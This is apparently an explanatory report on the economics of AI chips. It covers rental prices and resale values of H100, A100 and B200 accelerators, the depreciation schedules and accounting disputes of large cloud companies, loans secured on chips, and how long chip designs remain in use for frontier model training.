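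A used PC had lost 77 percent of its original price on average. Over the same time, new computers of equal quality had become 66 percent cheaper. Falling behind current models reduced the remaining value by 28 percent, the costs of installing and reselling the machine by about 21 percent, and age by only 7 percent. These percentages multiply, but on a logarithmic scale the effects can be added. On that scale, cheaper new computers account for two thirds of the loss, falling behind for about a fifth, resale costs for a tenth, and age for less than 4 percent. Newer machines caused the first two effects, which together make up about 86 percent of the loss.

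If the researchers had looked only at age, they would have concluded that PCs deteriorate by 15 to 25 percent a year. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Doms, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) used the same price guide and found that PCs lose about half their remaining value each year. It too attributes part of the loss to the falling price of new PCs.

The timing of the losses also suggests that newer machines caused them. Beyond the general fall in prices, a computer lost almost nothing when its processor was one generation behind the latest, over a third of its value when it was two behind, and 70 percent when it was three behind. For PCs with Intel's 486 processor, the estimated loss from falling behind was 14 percent in 1997, 45 percent in 1998 and 75 percent in 1999, as processors two and three generations newer spread. These figures come from a statistical model that treats each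 generation as a step, so the real changes were probably smoother.

Geske and colleagues point out that new software made old PCs less useful because a program that needs a 400-megahertz processor will not run well on two 200-megahertz machines. Developers can split most AI work across many chips, which protects older AI chips from some of this loss. But an old AI chip may use power that a newer one could put to better use, which was less of a concern with old PCs because they cost little to run.

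Geske and colleagues conclude that old computers would lose value more slowly if hardware progress slowed. If an interruption closed the chip factories, π in the ownership formula would rise from −33 percent to zero. The yearly cost of owning a chip would fall from 45 percent of its price to 12 percent, which would cover interest and failures.

Chips could therefore sell for more even if their rent stayed the same. When rent after running costs falls by a third a year, a chip is worth a little over two years of its current net rent. If buyers expected no new chips for five years and steady rent in the meantime, they could pay nearly four years of net rent, even if the chip became worthless afterward. Growing demand would also raise rents. Machine tools are a weak precedent. An earlier study by Ramey and Shapiro, mentioned by Geske and colleagues, found a premium for some very old models no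 longer in production, but this may be because only the best examples survived.

Factories might instead keep making the same chips without improving them. Competition would then keep the price of old chips close to that of new ones, less a discount for wear and the cost of resale. If a ban covered only large training runs, chips would still become obsolete. A chip in storage would lose value about as fast as one in use, but it would earn nothing.

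### What H100s and A100s have earned

The H100 went on sale during a shortage, and in the summer of 2023 it rented for more than $8 an hour. Over the next two years, rents fell as supply grew. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent on one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and then rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bases this series on a monthly survey of more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out. It takes the middle half of the prices they report and checks them against actual deals. This is better evidence than a list of advertised prices, because most rentals are private contracts. But the firm also arranges some deals and sells its more detailed data, so it is not a neutral observer.

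Other measures give different rents for the same chip. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose again in the week to November 28.

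| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Market rate | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | SemiAnalysis spot index | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | SemiAnalysis spot index | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
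| March 2026 | $2.82 | SemiAnalysis spot index | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | SemiAnalysis spot index | Zeoli |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual rentals | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rent | EconoTimes |

The often-quoted fall from $8 to $1.70 exaggerates the decline because it compares a market rate during a shortage with a one-year contract. The spot index, which tracks short-term rents, fell from $4.77 in mid-2024 to $2.75 in September 2026, or about 22 percent a year. The price of new computation fell faster, by 33 percent a year at Epoch AI's rate. For the H100 alone, the index combines market prices with the survey of contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so it is not purely a spot price.

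SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rebound. Companies began to use AI agents and image and video generators much more heavily, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, created demand outside the leading labs. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and they raised them by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers, which kept new chips off the market. New chips were no longer getting cheaper as fast as buyers had expected, which, under the ownership formula, raised the value of old ones. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rent they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

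The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli calculates a decline of 18 percent a year, although this compares Amazon's list price with later market prices. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which $0.05 is for electricity and the rest is for data center space. At six years old, it still passes the switch-off test because it rents for more than twice what it costs to run. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

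### Blackwell rents and resale prices

Even the newest chips lost value before prices rebounded. Nvidia's B200, the main chip of its Blackwell generation, rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025, and the cheapest offers had fallen to $2.80 by September, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, shows that in the three months to early December 2026 the B200's hourly price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's.

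These rents make it possible to apply the replacement test to real chips. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times as much power, so its performance per watt is only about 60 percent higher. That is much less than three years of improvement at Epoch AI's long-run rate. If the B200 offers the same performance per dollar as the GB200, and the other assumptions stay as before, an H100 renting for $2.75 earns about $1.70 an hour for each kilowatt of site power it uses. After purchase costs, a B200 would earn about $1.10 per kilowatt at SemiAnalysis's rent and $2.30 at Ornn's, so replacing the H100 would be profitable at Ornn's rent but not at SemiAnalysis's.

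According to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), a Hungarian report on data from the price tracker Silicon Data, used B200s were selling for 158 percent of their original price in October 2026. A100s and H100s also held their value better than expected. If an owner had to pay the B200 premium, it would roughly cancel that chip's advantage even at Ornn's rent.

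A year earlier, the post on DSHR's Blog had suggested that a lender who seized GPUs about a year after purchase might recover only 20 percent of their price. The B200 has kept much more of its price than that so far, though mainly because new chips are scarce.

Resale prices are weaker evidence than rents because the chips for sale are not typical of those in use. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that owners rarely move a rack once it has power, cooling and network connections. Loan agreements also forbid the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Public resale quotes therefore cover mostly loose chips, and nobody knows what a whole cluster would sell for.

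### Do AI chips have a three-year economic life?

*The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes an analysis by Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, who argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. By his figures, an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth.

Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, a yearly share of its purchase price, and a return on the capital. This is a reasonable way to judge whether buying the chip was a good investment, but it does not show when the owner will switch it off, because a chip that fails this test can still earn more than its running costs.

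The result also depends heavily on the rent. With Zeoli's figures for running cost and utilization, an H100 in its fourth year would earn about $8,000 after running costs at the October 2025 low of $1.70. If its $40,000 cost is spread over six years and the owner wants a 10 percent return, the chip loses about $2,700 that year. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35, the same calculation gives a profit of about $1,300. Three years looked like a plausible economic life at the bottom of the market, but it is probably too short at 2026 rents.

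Zeoli expects an H100 from 2023 to earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. By this estimate, the chip repays its purchase cost early in 2025, well before the low in rents. The estimate assumes that the owner rented the chip out at spot prices, but many owners had signed long contracts at other rates. It also assumes that rents will stay at $2.35 through the sixth year, which is the least certain part.

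Kshirsagar lists three conditions for resale value to justify a chip life of five or six years: there must be enough buyers for the old chips, new chips must not flood the market, and rents must show real demand for older models. He doubted all three in December 2025. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center products a year, far more than the usual buyers of second-hand chips could absorb. As an example of a flood of new supply, he cites Tesla, whose used cars lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after it cut the price of new ones.

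Kshirsagar writes that rents of $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100 had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but these rents were several times Zeoli's estimate of running costs. He also cites a Silicon Data figure that Blackwell chips are about 25 times more efficient. Peak speed accounts for only a small part of such a gain, so most of it would have to come from lower-precision arithmetic, faster memory and other advantages in particular workloads. He predicted that H100s would become uneconomical in power-limited data centers once Blackwell chips were widely available, but H100 rents rose when Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers in 2026.

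His point about buyers is stronger. A company that buys a used H100 needs power, cooling, a network and skilled staff. Most companies that have these already own AI chips, so in a downturn many of the likely buyers would be trying to sell their own.

Both sides are drawing conclusions from a market that has changed direction within a year. SemiAnalysis itself notes that six months before its March 2026 article on the shortage, most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling. The rebound shows only that a shortage can interrupt obsolescence. If better chips become plentiful again, the same pressure on older ones will return.

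### What would happen to rents if training stopped?

Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 suggest that a ban on frontier training would free at most about a fifth of the world's running chips. DSHR's Blog quotes a 2025 estimate that inference uses 80 to 90 percent of AI computing power, which would leave at most a fifth for training.

If a fifth of the chips came up for rent at once, the remaining users would have to take 25 percent more computation to keep every chip busy. Rents would fall by 20 percent if a 1 percent cut in price raised demand by about 1 percent, and by 36 percent if demand responded half as strongly. SemiAnalysis describes demand as relatively inelastic for now, which is closer to the second case. A 36 percent fall would take an H100 from $2.75 to about $1.76 an hour. This is close to the 2025 low on one-year contracts and still more than four times the running cost,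 so few owners would have a reason to switch their chips off.

A smaller release of chips in November 2026 gives some idea of how the market might react. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53. SpaceX also cut rents on small clusters of Blackwell chips from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. By the end of the month, Ornn's index for the B300 was 24 percent below its mid-October peak, and its index for the H200 was 16 percent below its early-November peak.

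The causes of this decline are unclear. A new US rule had just barred Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, which freed more capacity. Сизов quotes a manager at Ornn who saw only a one-time dip in the on-demand rental market, and a researcher at Silicon Data who found no effect on demand. The head of a small cloud company estimated that about one gigawatt of computing might return to the market, too little to create a glut. If these three are right, a loss of demand several times larger would still lower rents, but the market could recover.

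The recovery after a training ban would depend on how quickly other uses grew. If no new chips arrived and inference demand grew as fast as the stock of chips has been growing, about 2.6-fold a year, it would absorb the idle fifth in about three months. If factories kept running, inference would also have to absorb all the new chips, which could delay the recovery more than the chips the ban freed. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments will rise from 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

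Inference demand might also weaken, because much of the money for it comes from the same investors who pay for training. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI output has plunged while chip rents have risen, so AI companies pay more for computation and earn less from each use of it. Customers are using AI more, but their spending has slowed sharply, especially at the companies that use it most. High rents therefore depend partly on investors continuing to cover losses, and a training ban could make them less willing.

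A financial crash could push chip rental prices down to running costs, though probably not much lower, because owners would start switching chips off. The oldest chips would usually be switched off first. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed but costs about as much per hour to run, so it needs around three times the price per operation to break even. Both could stay on for a long time if the owner is locked into a lease for the building. Most of the A100's $0.40 hourly running cost is rent for space, which the owner would have to pay anyway. Switching the chip off would save only about five cents an hour in electricity.

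## How do companies write off AI chips, and why is it disputed?

In 2023, a cloud company paid $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server. Accountants charge that amount against the company's income over the chip's useful life, so it greatly affects reported profit, though it has no bearing on when to switch the chip off.

### One chip on three schedules

Most large owners use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. The yearly charge is (P − V) / L, where P is the purchase price, V is the residual value (what the company expects to get for the chip when it disposes of it) and L is the useful life in years. With no residual value, the yearly charge for the $40,000 chip is $13,333 over three years, $8,000 over five or $6,667 over six. The table gives the chip's book value on each schedule.

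| End of year | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,667 | $32,000 | $33,333 |
| 2 | $13,333 | $24,000 | $26,667 |
| 3 | 0 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $8,000 | $13,333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | $6,667 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company pays the full price at the start whichever useful life it assumes, and the charges always add up to $40,000. Compared with a three-year life, a six-year life only moves $20,000 of cost from the first three years to the next three.

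For a whole fleet, the effect depends on how fast spending grows. A company that spends the same amount every year eventually records the same annual depreciation on a three-year or six-year schedule, because each year it writes off either a third of the cost of three batches or a sixth of the cost of six. If it doubles its spending every year, the six-year schedule keeps annual depreciation 44 percent lower than the three-year schedule for as long as that growth lasts. This is why an obscure accounting estimate became the subject of public debate during the AI boom.

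When a company revises a chip's useful life, it spreads the remaining book value over the years that are left and doesn't restate earlier years. Suppose the chip is two years into a six-year schedule and the company cuts the life to five. The remaining $26,667 is then spread over three years, so the yearly charge rises from $6,667 to $8,889. That is more than the $8,000 it would have charged with a five-year life from the start, because it charged only $6,667 in each of the first two years.

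### How useful lives have changed since 2020

In 2020, several of the largest companies still wrote off servers over three years. By 2024, most had doubled that to six. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the useful lives given in the latest annual reports of five big buyers. The table adds Oracle, Nebius and the earlier changes, all from the companies' own filings. The dollar figures show each change's effect on costs in the year it began.

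| Company | Useful life of servers | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | 3 to 4 years in January 2020 (−$2.7 billion); 4 to 5 in January 2022 (−$3.6 billion); 5 to 6 in January 2024 (−$3.2 billion); 6 to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 (+$1.4 billion) |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 4 years in July 2020 (−$2.7 billion); 4 to 6 in July 2022 (−$3.7 billion) |
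| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | 3 to 4 years in January 2021 (−$2.6 billion); 4 to 6 in January 2023 (−$3.9 billion) |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 4 to 5 years in two steps in 2022 (−$0.9 billion); 5 to 5.5 for most equipment in January 2025 (−$2.9 billion) |
| Oracle | 6 years | 4 to 5 years in June 2022; 5 to 6 in June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in January 2023 (−$0.02 billion) |
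| Nebius | 4 years (in 2025) | None by 2025 |

None of the five companies Sean compares has a separate line for GPUs. The companies include AI chips in a wider category of servers and network equipment, which also covers the ordinary machines that store files and run websites. Ordinary machines made up most of the fleets when the first extensions took effect, so the operating experience behind those extensions is weak evidence about AI chips.

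On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some servers and network equipment, while Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon made the cut because technology was advancing faster, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. A table compiled from company filings by Hudson Labs, a financial research company, implies that the extra charge grew from $217 million in the first quarter to about $510 million in the fourth, as Amazon bought more of the affected equipment.

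Meta extended the estimated useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion. The change includes AI servers, since Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in January 2025 that the company expected to keep both its AI and its non-AI servers for about five and a half years. The filing doesn't separate the two, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $2.92 billion came from AI servers.

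The gap is wider between CoreWeave and Nebius, two specialist clouds that rent out Nvidia chips. A $40,000 chip depreciates by $6,667 a year on CoreWeave's six-year schedule and by $10,000 a year on the four-year schedule Nebius used in 2025. Switching to the longer schedule reduced CoreWeave's depreciation expense by only about $20 million in 2023 because the company was still small, but everything it has bought since then is also on that schedule.

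In July 2026, Microsoft extended the accounting lives of its data center and office buildings, though not its chips, from 15 to 25 years. It expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the next fiscal year. The change has a larger effect on reported capital spending. A long lease counts as capital spending if it covers most of a building's life, but the same lease covers a smaller share of a 25-year life and often doesn't count. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast to about $175 billion for this reason, although its investment plans had not changed.

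### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US mortgage market before the 2008 crash, attacked these schedules on social media in November 2025, calling understated depreciation "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27 percent and Meta's by about 21 percent.

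The estimate assumes a useful life of two to three years for the equipment, which Burry bases on how often Nvidia releases new products. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes his belief that this replacement cycle reflects the hardware's real economic life.

Burry's figure depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the companies buy equipment worth X at the start of each of the three years and write it off over six years, but it lasts only three. They then understate depreciation by one sixth of X per batch per year. By the end of 2028, the three batches have been in use for three, two and one years, so the total understatement is X. Leaving aside older equipment, Burry's figure therefore corresponds to purchases of $176 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the same purchases give an understatement of only about $35 billion.

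Spending has since grown well past that level. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft alone had capital expenditures of $41 billion, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. At that rate, its capital expenditures on short-lived assets would be about $110 billion a year. If Burry is right about lifespans, his estimate is now probably too low.

But the product cycle is a poor guide to lifespan, because a chip keeps earning money after its successor goes on sale. The A100 still rented for more than twice its running cost six years after its release. Failure rates don't support a three-year life either. Falling rents are the only remaining argument for one, and rents have recovered since October 2025.

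The charge of fraud is even weaker. National Law Review points out that under ASC 250, the US accounting standard on changed estimates, a company that revises a useful life because of new information is updating an estimate, not correcting an error. Auditors can challenge the evidence for the new estimate. Fraud would require managers to publish a useful life they did not believe in, and Burry's argument about product cycles is not evidence that they did.

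### The replies

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because of the longevity and utilization they have observed. Burry disputes those schedules, so they can't settle the matter. The claim about utilization is the useful part of the reply, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in making it because it sells the chips.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. This is plausible, because better software can get more output from the same chip. But it also helps newer chips, so the old ones may still fall behind. A year earlier, Nadella had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. The two remarks are compatible, but the earlier one shows that Microsoft took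 obsolescence seriously when it planned its purchases.

Cooper (2026) replies in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for the accounting website The Footnotes Analyst, that a useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, not a physical property of the chip. Meta can move an old chip to a less demanding internal task, while Amazon has to find a customer for it, so the two could honestly choose different lives for the same hardware.

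Residual value narrows the gap further. Suppose one company plans to sell its $40,000 chip after three years for $16,000, and another plans to run the same chip for six years until it is worthless. The first charges $8,000 a year and the second $6,667, so the first charge is only a fifth higher even though it is spread over half as many years. The first company's figure depends on the $16,000 being realistic, which is hard to check because few used clusters are sold.

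Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to choose realistic useful lives because mistakes eventually show up in the accounts. Alongside its 2025 change, for example, Amazon recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges for equipment it had decided to retire early. But executives may collect several years of bonuses before a write-off, and, as Cooper acknowledges, companies may exclude disposal losses from the adjusted profits they present to investors.

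Cooper mainly criticizes the accounting rules. International standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, as airlines do with an aircraft's frame and engines. US rules don't require this. If $25,000 of the $40,000 in the earlier example pays for a chip that lasts four years, and $15,000 pays for server and network equipment that lasts eight, separate schedules would charge $8,125 a year for the first four years and $1,875 a year for the next four. A single six-year schedule charges $6,667 a year throughout, which is too little while the chip is in use. Cooper thinks that depreciation of AI infrastructure may well be too low in its early years for this reason, even if the average life is right.

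### A level charge against falling income

Zeoli rejects Burry's argument about lifespans but agrees that current profits look better than they should. He thinks six years is a realistic lifespan and attributes the problem to straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year even though a chip earns most of its money early.

One way to correct the mismatch is to spread the purchase cost over the chip's life in proportion to the yearly earnings that Zeoli estimates for a 2023 H100. Another is double-declining balance, a standard accelerated method. Each year it writes off twice the straight-line percentage of the remaining book value, which is a third for a chip with a six-year life.

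| Year | Straight line | Double-declining balance | In proportion to Zeoli's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $13,333 | About $12,900 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $8,889 | About $7,100 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $5,926 | About $5,800 |

The accelerated method comes close to the pattern of earnings, and US rules would allow it. National Law Review notes that straight-line depreciation is an industry convention, and that a company may use any systematic and rational method. Under straight-line depreciation, an H100 that earns $32,500 in its first year shows a profit of $25,800, about a third more than the $19,600 it would show if depreciation followed earnings. By the third year, the straight-line charge is higher than one that follows earnings. Straight-line depreciation therefore distorts profit most when a fleet is young, as most AI fleets are now.

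Some of that early peak in earnings came from the 2023 shortage. Chips bought at the low point in October 2025 have probably earned more in 2026 than in their first months, so an accelerated schedule would have fit them poorly. The complaint is sound for a normal market, but in a shortage, such as one caused by closed factories, a chip's income might not fall at all.

### Rajgopal's reconstruction of Meta's fleet

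Outsiders could better judge the useful life a company assigns to its AI chips if they knew how old the chips were. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) tries to estimate the ages of Meta's chips from public data. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it did not rent computing power to outsiders, which made its numbers easier to interpret, and because it had disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals had. In January 2024, for example, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

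Rajgopal concludes that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that Meta's accounting is right or that the investment is worthwhile. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than its investors could earn elsewhere. It can also replace chips quickly even though the old ones have kept their value. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough about their chip fleets for investors to test these points separately.

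The dispute is partly about which value of a chip to use. Rajgopal distinguishes its historical cost less depreciation, its value in use (the cash it will earn for its owner), its exit value (what a buyer would pay) and its replacement value (what the same computing capability would cost today). For an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, these values can differ widely after three years. On Meta's 5.5-year schedule, the book value is about $18,200. Replacing the chip's computing power would cost roughly $12,100 if prices have fallen at the average rate Epoch AI estimates. But by Zeoli's figures, the chip will earn about $35,800 after running costs in its last three years. A critic can cite the replacement cost to argue that the book value is too high, and a defender can cite the future earnings to argue that it is too low.

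A reconstruction from public data can't close that gap. Meta uses its chips to rank advertisements and posts as well as to train models, and outsiders can't see how much cash a given chip brings in. Rajgopal notes that even inside the company it is hard to assign cash flows to one chip, because chips earn money jointly with software, data and engineers. For a company that never sells its chips, resale prices are only a cross-check. Studying Meta also limits how far the findings extend, because a company that rents out its chips is exposed to market rents in a way that Meta, as Rajgopal describes it, was not.

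### What happens in the accounts when chips stand idle

Companies usually don't start depreciating a chip until it enters service. Before then, they record equipment for unfinished data centers as "construction in progress." National Law Review put these balances at more than $100 billion for the hyperscalers in late 2025, including buildings as well as equipment. In a power shortage, new chips could therefore sit in a warehouse, still recorded at full cost, while better ones came onto the market.

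Switching off a chip that is already in service does not normally stop its depreciation. Under the international standard, IAS 16, depreciation continues when an asset becomes idle or its owner retires it from active use. It stops only when the asset is fully depreciated, sold, scrapped or classified as held for sale. Companies that depreciate by usage are an exception, because their charge can fall to zero when they produce nothing. The US standard, ASC 360, has much the same effect. A company may not treat a temporarily idle asset as abandoned, so straight-line depreciation continues. If the company decides to abandon the asset early, it must shorten the asset's remaining life and charge the cost faster.

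Idleness can also force a write-down, an immediate cut in book value. Under both sets of rules, companies must test an asset when there are signs that it may have lost value, such as a sharp fall in its market price or a major change in how the company uses it. The tests differ, and the difference could be large for a long interruption.

An H100 two years into a six-year depreciation schedule might have a book value of $26,667. Its owner expects it to stand idle for two years and then earn $14,000 a year for two more. The US test compares book value with the simple sum of expected future cash, which is $28,000. Because the sum is higher, the owner writes off nothing, even if the chip would sell for only $8,000 today. The international test discounts future cash for the wait. At 10 percent a year, the $28,000 is worth about $20,100 today, so the owner takes a loss of about $6,600.

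If the owner instead expects $13,000 a year, the total is $26,000, just below book value, and the chip fails the US test. The owner then has to write it down to its market value of $8,000, a loss of nearly $18,700. A small change in a forecast about the end of the interruption therefore raises the loss from zero to almost half the purchase price.

Rajgopal notes that companies usually apply the test to groups of assets. Idle training chips might not be written down because they belong to a data center whose other chips still make money. US rules forbid a company to reverse a write-down on equipment it keeps, while international rules require a reversal if the value recovers. Two identical clusters could therefore have very different book values after the same interruption.

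### Loans secured on chips

Depreciation involves no payment, so a company can survive a large charge if it has cash. Debt is more dangerous because it requires payments. The neoclouds have borrowed heavily to buy chips, often using the chips as security. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024.

In a typical arrangement, the borrower puts the chips and a customer's rental contract into a separate subsidiary. The lender advances money as the chips arrive, and the customer's payments go toward interest and principal before the parent company can take any profit. Many contracts require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. The lender therefore relies first on the customer's payments, and on the value of the chips only if those payments fall short.

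A company that borrows $30,000 toward a $40,000 chip, at 10 percent interest over five equal yearly payments, owes about $7,900 a year. With Zeoli's running cost of $0.40 an hour and the chip rented 70 percent of the time, the company needs a rent of about $1.69 an hour to meet the payments. That is almost exactly the low that one-year H100 contracts reached in October 2025. The chip is worth running at any rent above $0.40 an hour, so a borrower can go bankrupt while all its chips are still worth running.

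The effect on this borrower would depend heavily on the cause of the interruption. If a ban on frontier training pushed the H100's rent down by 36 percent, to about $1.76 an hour, the borrower would barely manage its loan payments. A factory shutdown would probably help it by making its chips scarcer. A financial crash could ruin it, because customers might default on their contracts just as refinancing became unavailable. A treaty that required owners to switch off their chips would eliminate its rental income, and customers might argue that the treaty released them from their contracts.

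A lender that expected a strong recovery might agree to wait for payment. If the interruption began after the first payment, the borrower would owe about $25,100 per chip. After two years without payments, interest would raise the debt to $30,400, slightly more than the original loan, and the chip securing it would be three years old. The lender could instead seize the chips, but selling them at $8,000 each would recover less than a third of the debt. A treaty that kept the chips under seal might prevent such a sale.

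Forced sales would not in themselves destroy computing power. A sensible lender would try to sell a working cluster whole, or hire another company to run it, because the chips are worth more with their power, cooling and network than sold separately. The buyers would be companies or governments that still had cash. Microsoft had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, after its spending on new equipment, which would buy more than two million used chips at $8,000 each, though its income might shrink in a crash too. Such sales could leave more of the compute stock in the hands of a few owners, any one of which could then attempt a larger training run. Computing power would be lost mainly where no buyer appeared and nobody paid for the building, the cooling and the staff.

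### Book value and computing power

Even an accurate balance sheet gives a poor estimate of how much computing a company could do after an interruption. On a six-year depreciation schedule, $1 billion of book value could be 30,000 H100s after one year or 50,000 after three. The older fleet has two thirds more computing power, minus a few failed chips. After six years, that fleet would have no book value but could still run.

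Changes to a schedule are more informative because they show what owners plan to do. When Amazon retired equipment early, it took machines out of service, which can reduce the compute stock if nobody else wants them. If chip factories closed, owners would have good reason to keep old chips and lengthen their useful lives, and depreciation would fall even though the hardware hadn't improved. Owners already keep old chips longer on a small scale when chips are scarce. An A100 that CoreWeave bought in 2022 will reach a book value of zero in 2028, a year before the company's new A100 rental contract ends.

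## How long do chips stay useful for frontier training?

Chip designs often stop being used for frontier training while most of the chips still work and earn rent. Epoch AI defines a chip's frontier lifespan as the time from its public release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median frontier lifespan is 3.9 years for the recent designs Epoch AI studied.

### Epoch AI's frontier lifespans

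Epoch AI's study counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The study covers 149 such models and 14 chip designs, and omits consumer graphics cards.

A chip design recently used to train a frontier model might be used to train another, so its lifespan isn't yet known. Epoch AI therefore excludes any design used to train a frontier model from the previous seven months. It chose seven months because, among modern chips, 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were shorter than that. This leaves twelve of the fourteen designs.

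| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

Epoch AI relies mainly on the newer group because large-scale industrial training began with the V100. Chip designs from the V100 onward were each used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for earlier designs.

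The median lifespan is based on only five designs. Even if these were independent random draws, the confidence interval for the true median would run from 2.3 to 4.5 years, at a confidence level of about 94 percent.

Leaving out designs still in use can make lifespans look too short, since a chip that has already lasted five years would not count. Publication dates make lifespans look slightly too long, because companies announce models weeks or months after training them. Missing data also add some noise. Epoch AI checked 88 frontier models and could not identify the chips used to train 24 of them, though it worked out that only nine of these could affect the result.

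A chip's useful life for frontier training is counted from the release of its design, not from when an owner installs it. An H100 bought two years after release would have only about 1.9 years of frontier use left at the median.

### What an old chip lacks

Most of an old chip's shortcomings make training slower or more expensive without making it impossible.

Older chips may lack the number formats used in newer training runs. Developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and partly to 8-bit, which is faster because each number takes up less space. The A100 doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the H100 doesn't support the 4-bit version, which Nvidia introduced with Blackwell. An older chip can do the same calculation in a larger format, but without the speedup. On an H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips it is 4.4 times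 as fast, according to a comment by the forum user Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so staying with 16-bit gives up more speed on newer chips. But 16-bit training is still common. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found only one model trained in 8-bit in a sample of recent models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

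Memory limits how much of a model each chip can hold. With a common training method, every parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) needs about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for the correction being calculated, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages based on past corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or 500 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. The chips also need room for intermediate results. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 800 terabytes, so lack of memory would rarely stop a run, but chips with less memory force developers to split the model into more pieces, and the chips then spend more time exchanging data.

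Old servers are at the greatest disadvantage during that exchange. An H100 server links eight chips at full speed, while a GB200 rack links 72. Outside the server, an H100's connection is roughly a tenth as fast. Developers can work around this by giving different servers different layers of the model, but some chips then sit idle until others finish. Adding more chips eventually stops helping, because each training step has to finish before the next begins.

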